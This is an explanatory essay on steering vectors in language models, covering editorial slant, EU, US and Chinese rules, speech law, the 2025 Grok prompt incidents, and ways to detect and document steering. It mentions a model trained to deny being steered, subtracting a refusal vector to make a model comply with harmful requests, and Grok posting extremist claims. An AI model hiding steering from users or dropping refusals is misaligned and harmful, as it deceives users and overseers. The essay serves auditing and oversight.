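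Steerable models let users decide what a model may say, which avoids imposing one company's values on everyone. They also make it easy for people to hear only what they already believe, and Fisher and colleagues point out that people prefer models that do this. The developer still has some responsibility, because it has to decide which perspectives to rule out, such as hate speech.

The remaining position is that a developer may have an editorial line, as a newspaper does. Private companies have free speech rights, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) provides the best argument for letting them use those rights. Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in late 2024. The results differed between regions and also within the United States, where Gemini was more favorable to figures associated with progressive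 values and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. They think this variety may be healthy, and warn that because nobody can define neutrality, a government could easily abuse the power to enforce it.

An editorial line is less defensible when a few companies supply most of the models. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics and can buy another paper. A person using a bank's chatbot may not know which model it runs on or how that model leans, and the alternatives may run on the same model. Buyl and colleagues therefore want transparency about design choices and protection against monopolies, and the comparison with newspapers is weak without both.

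### The same request from a school, a newspaper and a government

Suppose a country is debating whether to build a nuclear power station. A school, a newspaper and the government each ask a developer for a steering vector that makes a model's answers about nuclear power sound less alarming.

A change of tone can distort the content, as in the Finnair summary. Before considering who is asking, the developer therefore has to check that the calmer answers still include accidents, costs and waste. If they don't, nobody should get the vector.

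Strict neutrality seems to require turning down all three, but the unsteered tone isn't neutral either. If most of the training text on nuclear power was about disasters, the unsteered answers may be more frightening than the evidence justifies.

The school has a good reason to want a calmer tone if the answers are upsetting ten-year-olds, because its concern is then the pupils rather than the outcome of the debate. But pupils can't easily choose another school or recognize a slant, so a school should have less freedom than a publisher. If it wants a calm tone for the dangers of building the station but not for the dangers of not building it, such as power cuts, it is campaigning. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral aims from neutral effects, and according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutral effects impossible because schools inevitably influence the social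 climate. The school can still have a neutral aim and should pair the calmer tone with an Overton-pluralistic answer, which gives the case for each side.

The newspaper has the strongest claim to an editorial line. It can use the vector to draft opinion columns that support nuclear power if it tells readers where it stands. A tool that summarizes other people's articles is different, because readers expect the summary to reflect the article. The newspaper also has to check more than a few sample columns, because a model can appear to follow its reasoning without doing so. In one area that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested, models had similarly accurate output even though they followed an organization's decision process to very different degrees.

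For the government, the answer depends on which model it wants to change. An assistant on the energy ministry's own website can present the ministry's case, since visitors know whose case it is and can discount it. Changing the developer's general model would put the government's preferred tone into every product built on that model, and users would not know where it came from. Waight and colleagues have the same worry about state media, because a model separates an opinion from its source. A developer may also find it hard to refuse a government, which can punish it in ways the school and the newspaper cannot. The developer should still refuse to change its general model at the government's request, even if the calmer tone is more accurate. If the evidence supports that tone, the developer can adopt it for that reason, announce the change, and keep it when a government that opposes nuclear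 power takes office.

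## Rules and disclosure for controlled outputs

A developer that refuses to change its general model for a government is following its own policy, because the law seldom deals with steering as such. None of the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States or China mentions steering vectors. They regulate harm, content or what companies must tell people, so a steered model can break them in the same ways as a prompted or fine-tuned one. This is how they stood in December 2026:

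| Rule | Covers the method? | Covers the content? | Duty to tell users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Not tone or political slant | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | Yes, that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| US order on federal purchasing | Yes, any deliberate encoding of ideological judgments | Yes, in models that agencies buy | Indirectly, since judgments that users can readily see are exempt |
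| China's generative AI rules | No | Yes, in services offered to the public | Yes, that the content is AI-made |

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It distinguishes a provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses one in its work. A hotel chain that builds a travel assistant from a downloadable model and offers it to customers would probably count as a provider.

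Article 5 has applied since February 2, 2025. It bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

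A hidden vector that favors the chain's own hotels could meet the first three conditions, but paying a little too much for a room is hardly significant harm. A vector that makes a health assistant play down reasons to see a doctor comes much closer to causing such harm. The Act's preamble adds that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The ban is therefore much narrower than Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, which requires no further harm.

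The third condition is hard for outsiders to prove. But a company that compares bookings with and without its vector, a routine marketing test, produces the evidence itself. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to add bans on AI-made intimate images of real people who did not consent and on AI-made child sexual abuse material. The existing bans stayed in force throughout, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out, but companies got more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems.

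Steering a model doesn't usually make a company responsible for the underlying model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Computing a difference-of-means vector takes far less.

### What the EU requires companies to tell people

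Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-made content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-made text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

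The information must be clear and accessible, and must reach people no later than their first interaction with the system, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to add the marks. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

None of these duties requires anyone to disclose that a text is slanted. A summary could turn criticism of Finnair into praise and still carry an accurate label saying that AI wrote it. The newspaper that uses a vector to draft columns in favor of nuclear power would not need even that label if an editor checked the columns and took responsibility for them.

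Marking text can itself involve steering. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the previous token to split the vocabulary into two random lists, then add a constant to the logits of one list. If the lists are equally likely to begin with, adding 2 raises the chance of a token from the favored list from 50 to 88 percent. A detector that can reproduce the lists can identify the text as AI-made by counting the favored tokens, but the count gives no information about any other steering vector.

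In July 2026, the European Commission approved the text of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which cover Article 50 of the AI Act. The guidelines were to become applicable only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The duties come from the Act, so their start did not depend on the guidelines' adoption.

Older consumer law is stricter about sponsored answers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content and undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. It is less certain how far a chatbot's recommendation counts as editorial content or a search result.

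### The US order on "woke AI"

The American rule comes closest to regulating steering directly, but it covers only federal purchases. President Trump signed it on July 23, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

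The second principle applies to any technique. A hidden vector or a hidden instruction that made a model's answers about immigration more favorable would violate it, but unintended bias would not. The exception lets vendors comply by being open, and the order allows them to do this by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. But a system prompt would not reveal a steering vector, so a vendor that steers its model would have to disclose more than the prompt.

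The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, directs agencies to request at least four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary card describing the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that break the principles

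For uses that need more assurance, agencies can also ask for bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts, and ask about any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose any "additional controls" that modify its output, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. Steering vectors aren't among the listed examples but fit the description.

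Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Lawfare, a publication on law and security, criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for exempting existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, but the second is slightly overstated, because the memo directs agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

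The wording softened as it reached contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much government purchasing, circulated drafts in March and June 2026. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. It dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and calls for "reasonable efforts" by vendors to make the model factual and objective, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

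Two other terms matter more for steering. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and a vendor has seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. Adding a steering vector during a contract could easily be such a change. But a vendor can report the effect only if it has tested for it, and steering often has side effects in subjects far from the target.

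The Pentagon kept closer to the original. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes October 20 contract templates that help officials "document, solicit, and enforce" the two principles, which the accompanying memo calls mandatory. A vendor selling the same model to several agencies may therefore face different wording in each contract.

### China's rules on content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold core socialist values, and they prohibit content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, among other things. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (for example, through further training), and report it to the authorities.

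A 2024 technical standard made this measurable. It calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also calls for two sets of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes harmless questions about Chinese politics, culture and history. Without the second limit, a developer could pass by making the model refuse every question about politics.

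A provider can reach these figures with filters, fine-tuning or a vector that promotes refusal. The rules apply to the result, so a provider can't avoid them by changing the technique. Pan and Xu's refusal rates are consistent with such requirements but don't prove that the requirements caused the refusals.

Since September 2025, China's separate labeling rules have required a visible label on AI-made text and a hidden one in file metadata. As in the EU, the label identifies the content as AI-made but doesn't show whose values shaped it. The country's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover algorithms that generate content, go somewhat further by requiring services to publish an algorithm's basic principles and purpose. As written, that requirement might cover steering, but a general statement of purpose would hardly show readers which answers the steering changed.

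### Is a model's output protected speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how far governments can regulate what models write. It doesn't restrict companies, so it gives nobody a right to an unsteered model. People disagree about whether model output counts as speech and, if so, whose speech it is.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the law should generally protect AI output. They reason that a company expresses itself through its choices about what a model will write, and that users have rights to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech. These user rights could protect output even if the company had no message of its own.

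Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model can write almost anything, and its developer neither knows nor intends the particular sentences, so those sentences do not communicate the developer's ideas. He also worries that full protection would make it very hard for governments to regulate dangerous output.

Courts have only partly answered whether AI output counts as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive, but it did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett suggested that leaving such choices to an AI might weaken the link to a human speaker. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech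 in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled without a final ruling on the question.

Deliberate steering complicates Salib's argument. A deployer that adds a vector to make answers favor nuclear power has chosen a message, much as an editor does, even if the model generates the words. That choice could also count against the deployer if steered answers mislead customers, because the deployer can't easily claim that the model produced the slant by itself.

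Procurement also raises the question of whether the government is compelling speech. The government can choose what it buys, and an agency that commissions a speech may specify what the speech should argue. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American health groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of funding. That condition affected what the groups could say outside the program the government was funding.

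Whether the "woke AI" order goes too far in this way depends partly on engineering. If a vendor has to retrain its general model to win a contract, the government's condition affects every other customer, but if the vendor can leave that model frozen and add a prompt or vector, it affects only the government's copy. The order applies to how a model is "developed", and the GSA clause to how vendors "design, train, and configure" it, so both can reach beyond that copy. The order does allow compliance through disclosure and warns against regulating the private market. But the only ideology it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which makes it look more like a preference between viewpoints than a demand for neutrality.

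Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that an early GSA draft barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Vendors would have had to supply answers they had decided their models shouldn't give. They can decline to sell, but they can lose a lot of business. Shortly before that draft, federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over permitted uses, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

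### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Companies' own commitments matter more to most chatbot users than rules for federal agencies do. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibit the models from pursuing an agenda with the user, whether openly or by stressing some viewpoints and leaving out others. OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions take priority over users'. Users and developers can still ask for one-sided work, such as a persuasive essay.

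Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also rules out hidden agendas. It compares an operator (a business that builds on Claude) to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. An operator can give Claude a different name and personality, restrict its subjects or keep the system prompt confidential. It can't turn Claude against users' basic interests, for example by having Claude manipulate them with false urgency.

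These commitments don't fully cover steering, because they mostly concern how a model should respond to instructions. If the hotel chain writes "never mention cheaper competitors" in a prompt, the model processes this as a request, and its training can lead it to refuse or to tell the customer there is something it can't discuss. A steering vector changes the hidden states the model would use to decide whether to refuse, without giving it a request it could refuse.

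In practice the gap concerns the developers themselves and anyone who steers a downloadable model. OpenAI has partly closed it for its own products by promising further openness when it significantly adapts its models' behavior, for example through system messages or because of local laws. A vector that changed political answers should count as such an adaptation. Such promises also have some legal force, since the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its product, though someone would first have to discover that the company had broken its promise.

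### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

The Grok incident shows how control can fail inside a company. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI, which makes Grok, changed the prompt for the version that replies to posts on the social network X. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political subject. Grok then began replying to unrelated posts with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

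Users found the problem by reading Grok's replies, which were public. The subject had nothing to do with the questions, so people could collect dozens of examples within hours. Some asked Grok for an explanation, and several replies cited its instructions. This was a useful clue but weak evidence, because chatbots' explanations of their own output are often made up.

xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process. It did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the replies around the clock. The review requirement addressed the actual failure, which was that one person could change what Grok told the public with nobody else checking.

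Publishing the prompts helped outsiders, but it did not prevent another incident in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to code that ran before the model, which added outdated instructions to the model's input for 16 hours. Readers of a published prompt see only the text the company includes, and have to trust that nothing else reaches the model.

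The May change to Grok would have been harder to trace if it had been made with a steering vector, because Grok's instructions were text that the model could repeat and investigators could read. The change was also easy to notice because it affected answers about unrelated topics, such as baseball. People asking about those topics would not have noticed a change that made only Grok's answers about South Africa slightly more alarming.

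### Can anyone detect a steering vector?

The simplest way to test whether a model is being steered would be to ask it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept vector to their hidden states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines whether a model's report of steering shows that it has detected the steering.

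They were concerned that the original test had only normal and steered trials, so a model could score well by detecting that something was odd, even if it couldn't detect a change to its hidden states. They therefore added a third kind of trial, which had no steering but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

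When the only possible answers were "steered" and "normal", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B repeated Claude's success, often reporting steering on steered trials and rarely on normal ones. But they also labeled the manipulated prompts as steering. When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, steering and neither, Llama scored close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered "neither". Gemma 3 27B also passed the first test and failed the second. Another Qwen model almost never reported steering.

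This distinction may not matter to someone checking a chatbot, who would want to find either a hidden prompt or a hidden vector. The more serious problem is that the test conditions strongly favored the models. The researchers told them that steering was possible, and reported results for the layer and strength at which each model detected it best. Even then, detection varied a great deal between concepts. A deployer that wanted to hide a vector could use a lower strength or train the model to deny being steered, so a chatbot's denial is very weak evidence that it isn't being steered.

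Another approach is to compare outputs. Suppose the hotel chain's assistant recommends the chain's own hotels in 20 percent of answers without steering and in 30 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

answers from each version. For a rise from 20 to 22 percent, the number is about 6,500. This is affordable for a regulator, but out of reach for a customer with one question. It also requires an unsteered version to compare with, which the company may be the only one to have. And the test shows only that the two versions differ, since a prompt or fine-tuning could produce the same result.

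An auditor with access to the system itself can detect steering more reliably than one testing it from outside. With the original weights and a log of answers, the auditor can run the same tokens through the frozen model and compare their probabilities with those the deployed system recorded. A mismatch larger than rounding error means that something altered the computation. Fan and colleagues use much the same comparison to predict whether steering will succeed. The auditor still has to trust that the logs are complete and that the audited system is the one customers use. Detection from outside is too unreliable to replace disclosure by the deployer.

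### A record that a deployer could keep

Someone at the company knows about the vector when it goes into use, and writing down what they know costs little. The budget office's memo offers a partial model. It expects agencies that develop their own models to document the training, the evaluations, the controls built into the model and how they use feedback. A record for a steering vector can be shorter. This one, with invented figures, is for a hotel chain that has decided to favor its own hotels openly:

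| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Recommends the chain's own hotels first |
| Reason | Increases bookings; mainly benefits the chain |
| Data | 200 contrast pairs in English, written by the marketing team and stored with the vector |
| Layer | Difference of means at layer 15 of a named model version, added to every token of the answer |
| Strength | 6, or 40 percent of the typical hidden-state size, chosen on 200 tuning prompts |
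| Test results | Own hotels in 71 percent of answers, compared with 22 percent unsteered and 54 percent prompted; price errors up from 2 to 3 percent; less fluent in Spanish |
| Approver | The head of customer service, who did not build the vector; review due in six months |
| Notice to users | "We recommend our own hotels first", above each answer, with a button to turn this off |

The reason should name who benefits, because a vague entry such as "improves the customer experience" would fit almost any vector. The test results should include failures. In this example, the rise in price errors might matter more to customers than the favoritism, and a reviewer who saw only the 71 percent figure would miss those errors.

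The record also needs a fingerprint of the vector file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if any number in the file changes. An auditor can then check that the vector in use is the approved one. Any change to the strength, layer or model version needs a new entry and new tests.

Customers need the notice, but the deployer can give the vector and its test results to auditors rather than the public. There is sometimes a good reason to keep the vector private. For example, anyone with the same downloadable model could subtract a published refusal vector to make the model comply with harmful requests. The deployer can publish the attribute, the reason and the approver's role because they don't carry this risk.

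An employee who wants to slant a model secretly will not record the change. To prevent this, the software can refuse to load any vector that lacks a matching fingerprint and a second person's approval. xAI promised a similar check on prompts after the May 2025 incident, but the check would also have had to cover the surrounding code to prevent the July incident.
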